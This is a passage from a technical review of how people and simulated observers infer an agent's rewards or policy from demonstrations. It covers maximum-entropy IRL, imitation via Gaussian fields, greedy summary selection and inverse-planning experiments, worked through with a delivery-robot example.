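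Strategy distance is 0 if two trajectories are of the same type and infinite otherwise. In the driving study, the self-driving car can merge ahead of the other car or behind it. If the other car is in front, the self-driving car can stay behind or pass, and if the other car is tailgating, the self-driving car can change lanes or speed up. An observer who uses this distance treats two merges behind the other car as the same, even if one leaves a wide gap and the other nearly clips the car. Elimination and downweighting are identical under this distance because e to the minus infinity is 0, so Huang and colleagues have five distinct models instead of six.

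### The trips past the mud, seen roughly

The delivery robot's detour shows what the tolerance does. Going round the mud took four steps, and going straight would have taken two steps and crossed one patch. Suppose the observer knows that each step loses the robot 1, and has to work out only the penalty for mud, m. If m is less than 2, the robot should have gone straight, and the detour lost it 2 − m, which is the reward distance. The table shows the factor by which the detour multiplies the probability of each candidate. (The last column is for maximum-entropy IRL, a related model explained below, and assumes that these two routes are the only ones.)

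| Penalty m | Reward distance | Exact | Elimination, τ = 1 | Downweighting, λ = 1 | Maximum-entropy IRL, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

The exact observer concludes that m is at least 2, and the observer with a tolerance of 1 concludes only that it is at least 1. From the robot's other trip, straight across the wider mud, the exact observer concludes that m is at most 4 and the tolerant one that it is at most 5. After both demonstrations, the tolerant observer's range is twice as wide.

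The tolerant observer learns more from larger maps. Suppose the robot takes a six-step detour around three patches in a row. The exact observer still learns only that m ≥ 2, because the trade is still two steps per patch. The tolerant observer assumes the robot loses at most 1 by taking the detour, so 6 − 3m ≤ 1 and m is at least 1⅔. The tolerance is a fixed amount of reward, so it matters less when the totals are larger. A designer who expects people to infer roughly should therefore prefer demonstrations with larger totals, even if a small map would show the same trade-off.

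Reward distance depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight doubles d, so two candidates that would produce identical behaviour everywhere can lose different amounts of probability from the same demonstration. The other two distances don't have this problem.

When the observer compares routes by physical distance, their conclusions depend on the layout of the map. If the robot waits at its destination after arriving, the detour and the straight route are 0.96 squares apart on average, while the routes through and around the wider mud are about 1.6 squares apart. An observer who overlooks differences of up to one square learns nothing from the detour, but rules out every penalty above 4 when the robot crosses the wider mud, so they learn an upper limit on the penalty but no lower limit. This observer also gives no credit to a penalty that is nearly right. Penalties of 0 and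 1.9 are equally far from the detour because both send the robot straight ahead.

### Why one of these models is maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn the route preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from GPS records. Drivers don't always take the best route, so the model has to allow for imperfect behaviour. It makes a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with its reward:

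P(ξ | w) = e^(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Dividing by Z(w), the sum of e^(w·φ) over every trajectory the driver could have taken, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The name comes from the formula's derivation. Many distributions over routes match the feature totals of the observed trips, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no route more than those totals require.

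The rough observer has a different source of error. The agent behaves optimally, and the mistakes are in the observer's judgement. Yet downweighting by reward distance leads to the same model. Substituting the definition of d gives

e^(−λd) = e^(λ w·φ(ξ)) / e^(λ w·φ(ξ_w))

For any given w, the denominator is the same for all trajectories, so it cancels when we rescale the values to add up to 1 over all trajectories. This leaves the formula of Ziebart and colleagues, with every reward multiplied by λ.

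The rescaling step matters because the observer is comparing candidates, and Z(w) differs between them. Huang and colleagues left it out of their experiments after noticing that it made little difference. On the mud map it does make a difference. Without rescaling, the detour supports penalties of 2, 3 and 6 equally, because it is optimal under all three. With rescaling, a maximum-entropy observer favours 6, because a robot with a penalty of 2 would be indifferent between the two routes and would have gone straight half the time. In the extreme case, weights that make the agent indifferent between all trajectories never lose any probability without rescaling, whatever the agent does.

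### Choosing environments one at a time

Given one of these models, the selector looks for the environments that lead the observer to assign the highest probability to the true weights, w*. Because there are too many combinations of environments to try them all, Huang and colleagues add one at a time, always choosing the one that raises this probability most. They estimate the probability from a uniform sample of candidate weights, and stop at ten examples, or earlier if no further example would help.

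For an observer who eliminates and starts with a uniform prior, this greedy choice is close to optimal. Each environment rules out a fixed set of candidates, whatever the observer has seen before, and w* always survives because its distance is 0. If 40 of 1,000 candidates are left, w* has a probability of 1/40, so raising its probability is the same as ruling out more candidates. Because the sets can overlap, the number ruled out is submodular, like the volumes in the previous section. The greedy choice therefore rules out at least 63% as many wrong candidates as the best choice of the same number of environments.

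That guarantee covers the number of candidates removed, not the probability of w*, which Huang and colleagues set out to maximise. If the best ten environments would leave only w*, the greedy ten might leave 367 wrong candidates alongside it, and the probability of w* would be 1/368 instead of 1. This is a worst case, and greedy selection may do much better in practice.

Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, distinguish these two quantities. They teach online workers to classify images, for example as butterflies or moths, and want the fewest examples that bring a worker's expected error below some limit. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact algorithm is known. Their algorithm picks examples by how much probability they remove from wrong hypotheses before rescaling. This quantity is submodular even if the learner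 only downweights hypotheses instead of ruling them out.

The same reasoning extends the guarantee of Huang and colleagues to downweighting, and to any prior. The true weights w* keep their full value in every environment. Each demonstration multiplies a wrong candidate's value by a factor between 0 and 1, and the same factor removes less from a value that is already small. Greedy selection is therefore near-optimal in the total value it removes, provided the designer leaves out the rescaling by Z(w), which would also change the value of w*.

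Singla and colleagues also weight each wrong hypothesis by the share of images it would misclassify, whereas Huang and colleagues treat all wrong weights equally. For the delivery robot, a demonstration that rules out ten penalties between 2.8 and 3 would count as much as one that rules out ten between 0 and 0.2, though an observer who believes the penalty is 2.9 will predict almost every journey correctly. Weighting each candidate penalty by how many journeys it would predict incorrectly would fix this.

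Learners in the model of Singla and colleagues don't have to keep track of probabilities for thousands of candidate weights, which may seem implausible for a person. Each learner keeps a single hypothesis until an example contradicts it, then jumps to another at random, favouring those that fit the examples so far. Singla and colleagues prove that the chance of a learner holding a given hypothesis at any point follows a belief that is updated much as above. A designer can therefore read P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) as the share of an audience who would currently assume w.

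### Where the tolerances come from

The settings τ and λ determine how much the observer learns from each example. Huang and colleagues chose them using assumptions about people rather than estimating them from people's answers. They reasoned that τ can't be so large that most environments teach nothing, because people are teachable, or so small that one or two examples are enough, because people infer roughly. For each model, they tried the powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and kept the settings where the whole sequence of examples raised the probability of w* by at least 0.1 over the first example alone. Of these, they used the setting where the selector showed the largest number of different examples.

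So these models assume, rather than show, that observers benefit from several examples. The settings are also coarse, each ten times the one before. The experiments with people, covered in a later section, use only one setting for each model, so if a model does badly, either its distance or its tolerance could be the cause. A designer could measure tolerance directly by showing people pairs of trajectories and finding how different two must be before people notice.

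### An observer who spreads known actions to similar states

The simplest imitating observer would copy the action from the most similar demonstration. Lage and colleagues use a Gaussian random field, which also accounts for how similar the undemonstrated states are to each other.

The method comes from Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, where the aim was to label a large dataset from a few labelled examples. Each state is a node in a graph, and the edge between two states has a weight v(s, s′) that is larger the more similar they are. Suppose there are only two actions, 0 and 1. Each demonstrated state keeps the agent's actual action. Every other state gets a number f(s), and the method chooses these numbers to minimise

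½ Σ v(s, s′) (f(s) − f(s′))²

summed over all pairs of states. A large difference between two similar states adds a lot to this total, so similar states end up with similar numbers. At the minimum, the number for each undemonstrated state is the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers:

f(s) = Σ v(s, s′) f(s′) / Σ v(s, s′)

A computer can solve all of these equations with a single matrix calculation. The observer then predicts action 1 wherever f(s) is above 0.5 and action 0 elsewhere.

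The value f(s) is also the probability that a random walk from the undemonstrated state s ends at a state where the agent took action 1. The walk keeps moving to neighbouring states, more often to similar ones, until it reaches a demonstrated state.

Suppose five states form a row, each connected only to its neighbours, with every weight equal to 1. The summary shows action 0 in the first state and action 1 in the last. *Random walks and electric networks* (Doyle and Snell, 2000) proves that the numbers in such a row rise in equal steps, so the three middle states get 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, each the average of the two beside it. The observer predicts action 0 in the second state and action 1 in the fourth. They are undecided about the third, which the rule sets to 0.

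Suppose the agent really takes action 1 in every state except the first. The observer is wrong about the second and third states, and the designer can add one more demonstration.

| State added | f, second state | f, third state | f, fourth state | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Second | shown | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.5 | shown | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.33 | 0.67 | shown | 1 |

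Lage and colleagues repeatedly add whichever demonstration leaves the fewest wrong predictions in the unseen states, until the summary is full. Their printed formula counts matching predictions instead of errors, but the text makes the intention clear. Here they add the second state, so the summary now shows the agent's action on either side of the point where its behaviour changes, much like the teacher's two items in the threshold example.

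The rule adapts an active learning algorithm, in which a learner chooses which examples to ask about. The learner doesn't know the answers, so it has to estimate how many errors each one would leave, but the designer of a summary knows what the agent does in every state and can count the errors. If the agent has more than two actions, Lage and colleagues run the method once for each action, labelling that action 1 and all the others 0.

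### When a true demonstration misleads

Showing an imitator more of the agent's behaviour can make their predictions worse. Take the same row of states, but let the agent take action 1 only in the third. If the summary shows only the two ends, the observer predicts action 0 throughout and makes one error. Suppose the second and fourth states are twice as similar to the third as to the ends. If the designer adds the third state to the summary, the numbers for the second and fourth rise to 0.67, so the observer wrongly predicts action 1 in both and makes two errors.

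The selection rule would therefore add the second or fourth state, and the observer would still believe that the agent never takes action 1. This may be the wrong choice for someone who has to supervise the agent, since an odd exception could be the most important thing to know about it. The submodularity argument also doesn't apply here, because it requires a quantity that more demonstrations can never reduce. An observer who eliminates weights can't get worse in this way, because the true weights are never eliminated.

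### What each observer has to know

Lage and colleagues compare the imitator with an IRL observer. They choose the IRL summaries with SCOT, stopping it when the budget of states runs out and adding random trajectories if it finishes early. The simulated observer then infers weights with maximum-entropy IRL, so it infers only roughly, although SCOT chooses examples for an exact observer.

| | IRL observer | Imitating observer |
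|---|---|---|
| Features | Those that the agent's reward depends on | Those that separate states where the agent acts differently |
| Measure of similarity | Only for rough inference, between trajectories | Between every pair of states |
| What each action leads to | Needed | Not needed |
| Planning | Needed, for every set of weights considered | Not needed |
| Policies the observer can represent | Those that are optimal under some reward weights | Those that take the same action in similar states |

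In principle, an IRL observer can learn any policy that maximises some reward. Huang and colleagues point out that writing the reward as a weighted sum of features does not restrict it, because the features can be as complicated as necessary. But the observer still has to know the features.

Lage and colleagues tried two similarity measures for the imitator: a Gaussian function of the distance between two states' features, and a polynomial function. The Gaussian has a length scale that determines how quickly similarity falls off. As the length scale shrinks towards zero, an unseen state takes the action of its nearest neighbour, as Zhu and colleagues note of their random-field method. Lage and colleagues chose the settings with which the simulated imitator best reconstructed the agent's policy from its own summaries, so they did not fit this model to people either.

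In the nine-by-nine grid world, the imitator can't represent the policy well. Each square has one of five colours, and each colour has its own reward, from −100 to 100. The IRL observer needs only the colours and a map, because planning with the right rewards gives the correct move from every square. The imitator compares squares by their own colour and the colours of their neighbours. But two squares that match in all of these can require opposite moves if the nearest good square is to the left of one and to the right of the other. The imitator will make the same prediction for both, whatever demonstrations it sees. Adding each square's position as a feature would separate them, but the imitator would then be memorising one map, and what it learned wouldn't apply to others.

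In Pac-Man, the agent goes to the nearest food it can reach without hitting the ghost. Lage and colleagues gave the imitator features for the direction of the nearest food and for whether there was a wall or ghost on each side. These features almost determine the right move, so copying works well. The IRL observer had features for distances and events, such as being caught by the ghost, and had to work out the moves by planning.

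The IRL observer is hard to apply to the HIV simulator because planning requires a table of which state follows which, and the simulator's six biomarkers vary continuously. Lage and colleagues built the table by grouping the states into 100 clusters. Predicting the most common action in each cluster is right more than 95% of the time, so the grouping loses little information about what the agent does. It may lose more about how each treatment changes the patient's state, which the IRL observer depends on.

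## Tests on simulated observers

Observer models are programs, so a researcher can give them a summary and measure what they learn from it. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar test a summarisation method this way in *PPS* (2024) because a researcher can read a simulated observer's beliefs directly, which is impossible with a person, and can easily try many observers in many settings. These tests can measure how much less an observer learns when the designer has assumed the wrong model, and whether any summaries work for several kinds of observer. They can't show which model describes people, because the researcher decides how the simulated observer reasons.

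### Seven observers of one car

Huang and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind before they tested their models on people. They chose a sequence of driving environments for each of their six models of rough inference and another for the exact observer, and made up an eighth sequence from random environments. They then showed all eight sequences to seven simulated observers, one for each model, and recorded the probability that each observer ended up assigning to the car's true weights. (Two of them, those who use strategy distance, were identical.)

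In the delivery robot example, suppose each observer considers only whole-number penalties for mud, from 0 to 6. After the detour and the crossing, the exact observer has 2, 3 and 4 left, so it gives the true penalty of 3 a probability of 1/3. The observer with a tolerance of 1 still has 1 to 5 left and gives the true penalty a probability of 1/5. The probability of the true penalty is a harsher measure than a prediction test, because probability given to nearly correct penalties doesn't count.

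Each observer learned most from its own matched sequence, which Huang and colleagues point out is by design, since they optimised each sequence for its observer. The exact observer learned the true weights perfectly from its own sequence, which was a single example, and from all the others, including the random one. The other observers learned little from the random sequence, probably because most environments separate the candidate weights only by differences too small for them to notice.

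Huang and colleagues conclude that exact inference is a poor model of real users, whose performance probably varies with the examples they see. The conclusion is plausible, but its premise about real users doesn't come from the simulation. The contrast between exact and rough observers also partly reflects the choice of tolerances, which Huang and colleagues set so that each rough observer would keep learning after the first example.

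Overestimating an observer's tolerance does less harm than underestimating it. A tolerant observer who compares rewards never rules out a candidate that the exact observer would keep, so any example that teaches the tolerant observer something teaches the exact observer at least as much. Some examples, however, teach only the exact observer. Suppose the only candidates for the mud penalty are 1 and 3. The exact observer rules out 1 after seeing the robot take either a two-step detour round one patch or a six-step detour round three patches, so a designer who assumes exact inference has no reason to prefer one detour to the other. An observer with a tolerance of 1 rules out the penalty of 1 only after the six-step detour, because a robot with that penalty would lose 3 by taking it. A designer who is unsure should therefore assume the more tolerant observer, even though this makes the summary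 longer.

Sequences chosen using physical distance were the most robust across the different observers. This is probably because two merges that look very different usually also differ in strategy and reward, so an example that visibly separates two candidates tends to separate them for the other observers too. But all these tests used one car with one set of weights, and that car was not especially cautious about other vehicles. A more defensive car might give a different ranking.

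### Imitators and planners with each other's summaries

All of Huang and colleagues' observers infer rewards. Lage and colleagues tested a more serious mismatch, in which the designer expects the observer to infer rewards (IRL) but the observer imitates (IL), or the other way round. In their grid world, Pac-Man game and HIV simulator, they chose summaries for each kind of observer, then gave every summary to both. They scored each reconstructed policy by its accuracy on states outside the summary and by value difference, averaging over 75 random restarts. Summaries had 24 states in the grid world and the HIV simulator, and 12 in Pac-Man.

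With matched summaries, the imitator was more accurate than the IRL observer in the HIV simulator and in Pac-Man, and less accurate in the grid world. The ranking by value difference was the same, except that the two observers did about equally well in Pac-Man. The result in the grid world depends somewhat on the length of the summary. The imitator kept improving with every increase in length that Lage and colleagues tried, up to 60 states. They chose 24 because the ranking of the best IRL settings did not change with longer summaries.

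In nearly every case, an observer did much better with the matched summary than with the mismatched one. The table gives the accuracies for the summaries that Lage and colleagues later showed to people. They chose these because the mismatch had a clear effect, so the gaps may be larger than usual. People had to answer the same nine questions, one for each test state.

| World | Summary chosen for | IL observer, all unseen states | IRL observer, all unseen states | IL observer, nine questions | IRL observer, nine questions |
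|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV simulator | IL observer | 89% | 44% | 67% | 33% |
| HIV simulator | IRL observer | 76% | 91% | 33% | 78% |
| Grid world | IL observer | 63% | 20% | 78% | 22% |
| Grid world | IRL observer | 24% | 91% | 11% | 100% |

In the grid world, the IRL observer predicted the agent's action correctly in 20% of the unseen states when given the imitator's summary, the same as guessing among the five actions. The imitator did little better with the IRL summary. In the HIV simulator, giving the imitator the IRL summary instead of its own lowered its accuracy by only 13 percentage points across all unseen states, but on the nine questions it fell from six correct answers to three. Lage and colleagues had chosen the questions so that each treatment was the right answer about equally often. The agent probably prescribes one treatment in most states, and the imitator may have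 learned little more than that treatment from the IRL summary.

These results show that a simulated observer can misjudge a summary. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* interprets a high score from its imitating classifier as a sign that the observer understands the agent's policy well. In the grid world, an imitator would have scored a respectable 63% on its own summary, but an observer who infers rewards learned nothing useful from it.

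The table also lets a designer who is unsure about the audience work out which summary to show. Suppose a share p of the audience imitates and the rest infer rewards. In the HIV simulator, the average accuracy over all unseen states is then

with the IL summary: 89p + 44(1 − p)

with the IRL summary: 76p + 91(1 − p)

The two are equal when p, the share of the audience that imitates, is about 0.78, so the designer should show the IRL summary unless p is higher. In the grid world, they are equal at about 65%. On the nine questions, these shares fall to 57% and 54%. So the choice depends on whether the designer cares about typical states or about a balanced set in which rare actions count as much as common ones. The calculation assumes that everyone in the audience reasons like one of the two programs.

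### Where the mismatch did no harm

Lage and colleagues report two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the IRL observer did about as well with the imitator's summary as with its own, on both measures. In the HIV simulator, the imitator had a low value difference with an IRL summary made of four-step trajectories, even though it predicted few of the agent's actions correctly. Its errors may have occurred where the choice of drugs matters little, or errors that gained reward may have offset errors that lost it. Accuracy is the better measure for a designer who wants people to anticipate the agent's next prescription.

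Random trajectories may explain the exception in Pac-Man. Lage and colleagues added them to an IRL summary whenever SCOT had covered all the inequalities and there was still room. The IRL observer in Pac-Man has only three features, so SCOT probably needed only a few demonstrations, and much of the summary may have been random. A summary chosen for an imitator could easily be as informative about the three feature weights as such a summary.

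This padding affects the other comparisons as well. The algorithm for the imitator chooses every example to reduce the number of wrong predictions, but the algorithm for the IRL observer may have chosen only part of its summary. Lage and colleagues could instead have filled the spare places with examples that help an imitator. In theory, this would have done the IRL observer little harm, since SCOT had already covered every inequality, and it might have narrowed the gap for the imitator. They did not test such a hybrid.

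The size of the penalty also depends on which IRL algorithm simulates the observer. Brown and Niekum's simulated learner was right in roughly 90% of states after about 18 random pairs. The imitator's summary in Lage and colleagues contained 24 pairs from a similar grid with fewer features, but their IRL observer did no better than chance. The pairs probably held enough information about the rewards. The maximum-entropy observer, which tries to match the features along whole trajectories, may have been unable to extract it from isolated steps. If so, the 20% in the table reflects a weakness of this program, and a person who infers rewards in another way might have learned a good deal from the same summary.

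### Summaries that serve both observers

A designer who doesn't know how people will generalise wants a summary that works however they do it. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, looked for such summaries in the same three worlds, with 20 restarts and somewhat longer summaries (48 states in the grid world and 24 in each of the others). Every observer was again most accurate with its matched summary, this time in Pac-Man too, so the earlier tie there may depend on the length of the summary or on the settings.

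In the grid world, no summary worked for both observers, although each summary showed 48 of the 81 squares. In Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, some mismatched summaries worked better than others. The Pac-Man imitator was more accurate with an IRL summary made of two-step trajectories than with one made of three-step or four-step trajectories. In the HIV simulator, IRL summaries made of two-step or three-step trajectories suited imitators better than those made of four-step ones. Longer trajectories fill more of the summary with consecutive states, which are often similar, so an imitator sees fewer distinct cases.

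The imitator's settings also affected how much an IRL observer learned from a summary chosen for an imitator. In the HIV simulator, the IRL observer learned more when the imitator's length scale was 10 than when it was 1. A designer who doesn't know which model is right can therefore try several trajectory lengths and length scales, and keep the summary whose usefulness drops least when a different observer reads it.

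The accuracies in the table above fit this pattern. In the HIV simulator, each observer is right in at least 76% of all unseen states after seeing the IRL summary, while one of them is right in only 44% after seeing the imitator's summary. A cautious designer would therefore choose the IRL summary. In the grid world, neither summary is a safe choice, because one of the two observers is near chance with either summary.

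Lopes and Melo give a simple algorithm for the related problem of finding demonstrations that teach every member of a mixed class rewards compatible with the task. Their classes contain only IRL learners, so the algorithm does not cover an audience in which some people imitate the demonstrations.

### Observers who already have beliefs

Huang and colleagues assumed that observers start with no preference among the candidate weights, but real observers may already be convinced that the robot will do something it won't. Qian and colleagues simulated such observers to test PPS, a system that asks observers questions to estimate what they believe, then chooses examples based on that estimate.

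The tests used a navigation task with 32 candidate policies and a rescue task with 24. Each task had six simulated observers with different initial beliefs. Some put a probability of 0.7 on a single policy, which might be the robot's real one, a very similar one or a very different one. Others put 0.35 on each of two policies. Every observer answered 50 quizzes of four questions about what the robot would do. PPS produced a fair estimate of the observer's belief after about three quizzes, or twelve questions.

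Qian and colleagues then compared PPS with a version without questions that assumed the same starting point for everyone. Both versions taught a simulated observer one policy and then a second, as if a software update had changed the robot's behaviour. The observer learned faster with PPS over five trials in each task.

This supports the claim that knowing an observer's starting beliefs helps, but only if the rest of the model is right. The simulated observers revised their beliefs with the same formula that PPS used to predict them. The candidate policies always included the robot's real policy and every policy an observer believed in. A person who expects behaviour the designers never thought of would break the last assumption.

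Narayan uses a simulated observer earlier in the process, to write the lessons. A particle filter, a collection of sampled reward weights, represents the learners' beliefs as a group. She samples from it to build a fixed sequence of demonstrations that get gradually harder and address misconceptions the group is likely to have.

### A Bayesian observer without a list of candidates

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, by Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, does away with the list. The paper appeared in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume that Alon, Barnby and colleagues edited. Earlier Bayesian methods need the true reward or policy to be among a finite set of candidates, and their computation grows with the size of the set. The observer in this paper knows how the agent's world works but can believe in any reward function R. They expect the agent to choose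 action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, R) = e^(αQ_R(s, a)) / Σ e^(αQ_R(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b, Q_R is the action value under R, and α says how reliably the agent picks the best action. After each set of demonstrations, Bayesian IRL produces a sample of rewards that represents the observer's belief. This is normally slow because the algorithm has to recompute the action values for every reward it considers. Choudhury and colleagues therefore use ValueWalk, a recent algorithm that searches over action values directly.

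They treat the choice of demonstrations as a planning problem. An "explainer" moves through the same world as the agent, but earns a different reward for each action:

R_E = P(a | s, R*) / (average of P(a | s, R) over the sampled rewards)

An action scores above 1 when it is more probable under the agent's true reward, R*, than the observer expects, and below 1 when it is less probable. The demonstrations come from the policy with the highest total score over a fixed number of steps.

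Suppose an observer of the delivery robot believes that mud carries no penalty. With α at 1 and each route treated as a single action, the two-step detour has a probability of 0.73 under the true reward and 0.12 under the observer's, so it scores about 6.1. Crossing the wider mud scores only 0.74 because this observer already expects it. The explainer therefore shows the detour. For an observer who believes the penalty is 6, the scores swap and the crossing is the better demonstration.

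The formula does not restrict the explainer to things the agent would really do. For the observer who believes the penalty is 6, a route straight through a single patch has a probability of 0.27 under the true reward and 0.018 under the observer's, which gives a score of about 15. The explainer would choose this route over the robot's actual crossing of the wider mud, although the real robot goes round a single patch. A designer could prevent this by allowing only the agent's own actions, as Lage and colleagues do.

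Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the method on a small grid with three goals that carry different rewards. They report that the observer's sampled rewards were closer to the true values for all three goals after the selected demonstrations than after ordinary expert ones, and that planning with those sampled rewards lost less reward. They give no figures for the improvement. They plan to compare the method with machine teaching methods such as SCOT and to test it with people. The evidence so far is that a simulated Bayesian observer learned more from demonstrations designed for a Bayesian observer than from unselected ones.

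## Psychological experiments on how people read others' actions

Simulated observers can't show how people reason, but psychologists have studied this directly. Many think that people understand an action by inferring a goal that would make it sensible, an idea called inverse planning. This is similar to how the IRL observer reasons, except that an observer using inverse planning usually infers a goal, such as a place the person wants to reach, rather than reward weights.

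### Guessing where an alien is going

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested this idea with animations of a dot moving around a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. They told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien that couldn't pass through walls and was heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. A wall rose from the bottom edge of the grid, sometimes with a gap in it. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 clips that stopped partway along a route, and rated how likely each goal was.

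The modelled observer expects the alien to take short routes but allows for mistakes. Each straight step counts as 1 and each diagonal step as √2. A parameter β sets how reliably the alien picks the best action, like α in the Bayesian model of Choudhury and colleagues.

People's ratings depended on routes the alien could have taken but didn't. When the alien went around a solid wall, participants thought it was about equally likely to be heading for A or B, since the shortest way to either led around the wall. When the wall had a gap that would have made a shorter route to B, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B after seeing the same path.

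Baker and colleagues compared three versions of this observer with a simple heuristic. In the first version the alien has one fixed goal, in the second its goal may change, and in the third it may visit another square on the way. The heuristic uses only the alien's latest move and picks the goal the alien was heading towards. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average ratings.

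| Model | Current goal (16 people) | Goal at an earlier moment (16 people) | Route from a new start (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Inverse planning had a correlation of 0.97 with people's judgements, but the heuristic reached 0.96 in the same experiment. In most clips the latest move pointed to the same goal as the whole path, so the two models made similar predictions. Their predictions differed mainly when the alien had just passed a wall with a gap and its latest moves fitted A and B equally well. People took its earlier path into account, which the heuristic could not do. The evidence favouring inverse planning in this experiment therefore comes from a small number of clips.

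### Predicting a route from a new start

The third experiment is the closest to a prediction test. People saw between one and four complete routes by the same alien, then judged which of two routes it would take from a different starting point. One route went directly to the goal and the other made a detour through a particular square.

People who had seen an alien's earlier routes bend through a square for no apparent reason expected it to take the detour again. Their confidence grew with each example and was greater when the bend was larger. If a wall explained the bend, they expected the direct route, although the earlier routes had all passed through the same square. An imitator who assumed that the alien would keep visiting the same squares would have expected the detour in both cases, so people were clearly doing more than copying the path. However, Baker and colleagues didn't test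 an imitating model, and one with a better measure of similarity might have done well.

The maze stayed the same between the examples and the question, whereas a policy summary has to prepare people for new maps. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe used the same approach in an earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, to predict what an agent will do when its surroundings change.

A designer using such a model must also choose its settings before seeing anyone's answers. Baker and colleagues fitted theirs afterwards, and the best values of β were 2, 0.5 and 5 in the three experiments. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, one of which wastes a single step. An observer with β at 5 gives the wasteful action a probability of 0.7%, and would treat it as strong evidence of another goal. If β is 0.5, the probability rises to 38% and the observer would learn almost nothing from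 the action.

The low value came from the second experiment, where the instructions said that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". Baker and colleagues suggest that this may have led people to expect more mistakes. If so, how a designer introduces the agent could change how much people learn from each demonstration. The value may also have been low because the second task was harder, as people had to judge what the alien had in mind at an earlier point on its route.

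The version of the observer model that best matched people's ratings also changed between experiments. Baker and colleagues propose that people infer what kind of goals an agent has from everything they see it do. In each experiment, the version they calculated to best explain all the routes was also the one that best matched people's ratings. Someone watching a summary may likewise be working out whether the agent has a single goal or several, while the designer's model fixes the answer in advance.

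### Doing a task and showing it

Baker's aliens were not trying to communicate anything. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found in two experiments that people act differently when they know someone will learn from their behaviour. In both, one group just did a task, while the other had to show it to a partner and could earn more if the partner learned from it.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Reaching a goal reveals which one it is, yet people who were trying to show which goal was theirs still tended to take the less ambiguous route. For example, if their goal was up and to the right and another was at the lower right, they were more likely to go up first. Across two of the goals, they took the less ambiguous route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task.

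Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in two steps. The first is a Bayesian observer like those in the earlier sections, who assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task and gives each reward R a probability P_observe(R | j) after seeing a trajectory j. The second is a teacher who picks trajectories according to what that observer would conclude:

P_show(j | R) ∝ P_observe(R | j)^α

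When α is 0, the teacher chooses a trajectory at random, and as α grows, the teacher becomes more likely to choose the one that best conveys the reward. Ho and colleagues compare this to teaching someone the even numbers. Both "2, 2, 2" and "2, 18, 202" are correct examples, but a learner who sees the first set will probably think the concept is "the number 2".

In the second experiment, rewards depended on tile colour. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points. People who were showing the task visited a greater variety of coloured tiles and stayed on them when they could have used plain ones. They also returned more often to squares they had already visited, on average 1.38 times compared with 0.10 times for people who were doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the rewards better from the showing group's trajectories.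 Ho and colleagues didn't test whether human observers would also learn more from them.

These demonstrators lost no points by wandering over safe tiles, and the two groups scored about the same. The delivery robot loses reward with every step, so the same wandering would mislead an exact observer, who treats extra steps as deliberate.

### An observer who knows the examples were chosen

The observer models in the earlier sections mostly don't account for how each demonstration was chosen, but people who watch a policy summary usually know that somebody selected it. Suppose the robot's penalty for a patch of mud is 1, 3 or 5, and the designer can show one of two maps. Going around a single patch takes two extra steps on the first map and four on the second. The observer sees the robot take the two-step detour.

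An observer who takes this at face value rules out a penalty of 1 and finds 3 and 5 equally likely. An observer who knows that the designer chose the map can infer more. If the penalty were 5, the designer could have revealed it by showing the four-step detour, whereas neither map would reveal a penalty of 3. Under the formula of Ho and colleagues with α at 1, the designer would choose the first map half the time if the penalty were 3, and a third of the time if it were 5. The observer therefore gives 3 a probability of 0.6. An observer who thinks the designer always makes the best choice becomes certain that the penalty is 3.

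This is useful if the penalty is 3, because the observer learns from one example what would otherwise take two. But if the penalty is 5, and the designer chose the first map using an importance heuristic or because a recording of it happened to be available, the observer becomes confident of the wrong answer and expects the robot to drive through mud to save four steps. The observer would have been better off taking the demonstration at face value.

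The direction of the error depends on what the observer thinks the designer could have shown. In an earlier section, the observer who expected the robot to go round any patch of mud had assumed there was room for a second example. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes a more general problem, which is that models in which teacher and learner reason about each other typically have many possible solutions, so something else must settle which one the two people use. When summarising an agent's behaviour, the designer could tell observers how many examples there are and how they were chosen.

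There is some evidence that people reason about a teacher's choices. Ho and Griffiths (2021) report in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that models of such reasoning successfully describe how adults and children teach and learn concepts from examples. Later work extends the idea to actions. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* models observers who think about what a demonstrator means to communicate, and in *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues develop an account of how people plan and interpret such demonstrations.

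These models concern a demonstrator who is trying to communicate, whereas in a policy summary the robot just acts and somebody else picks the clip. Observers may confuse the two. Someone who thinks the robot is performing for them might see its detour as exaggerated to show that mud is bad, rather than as evidence that it would really take two extra steps to avoid it.

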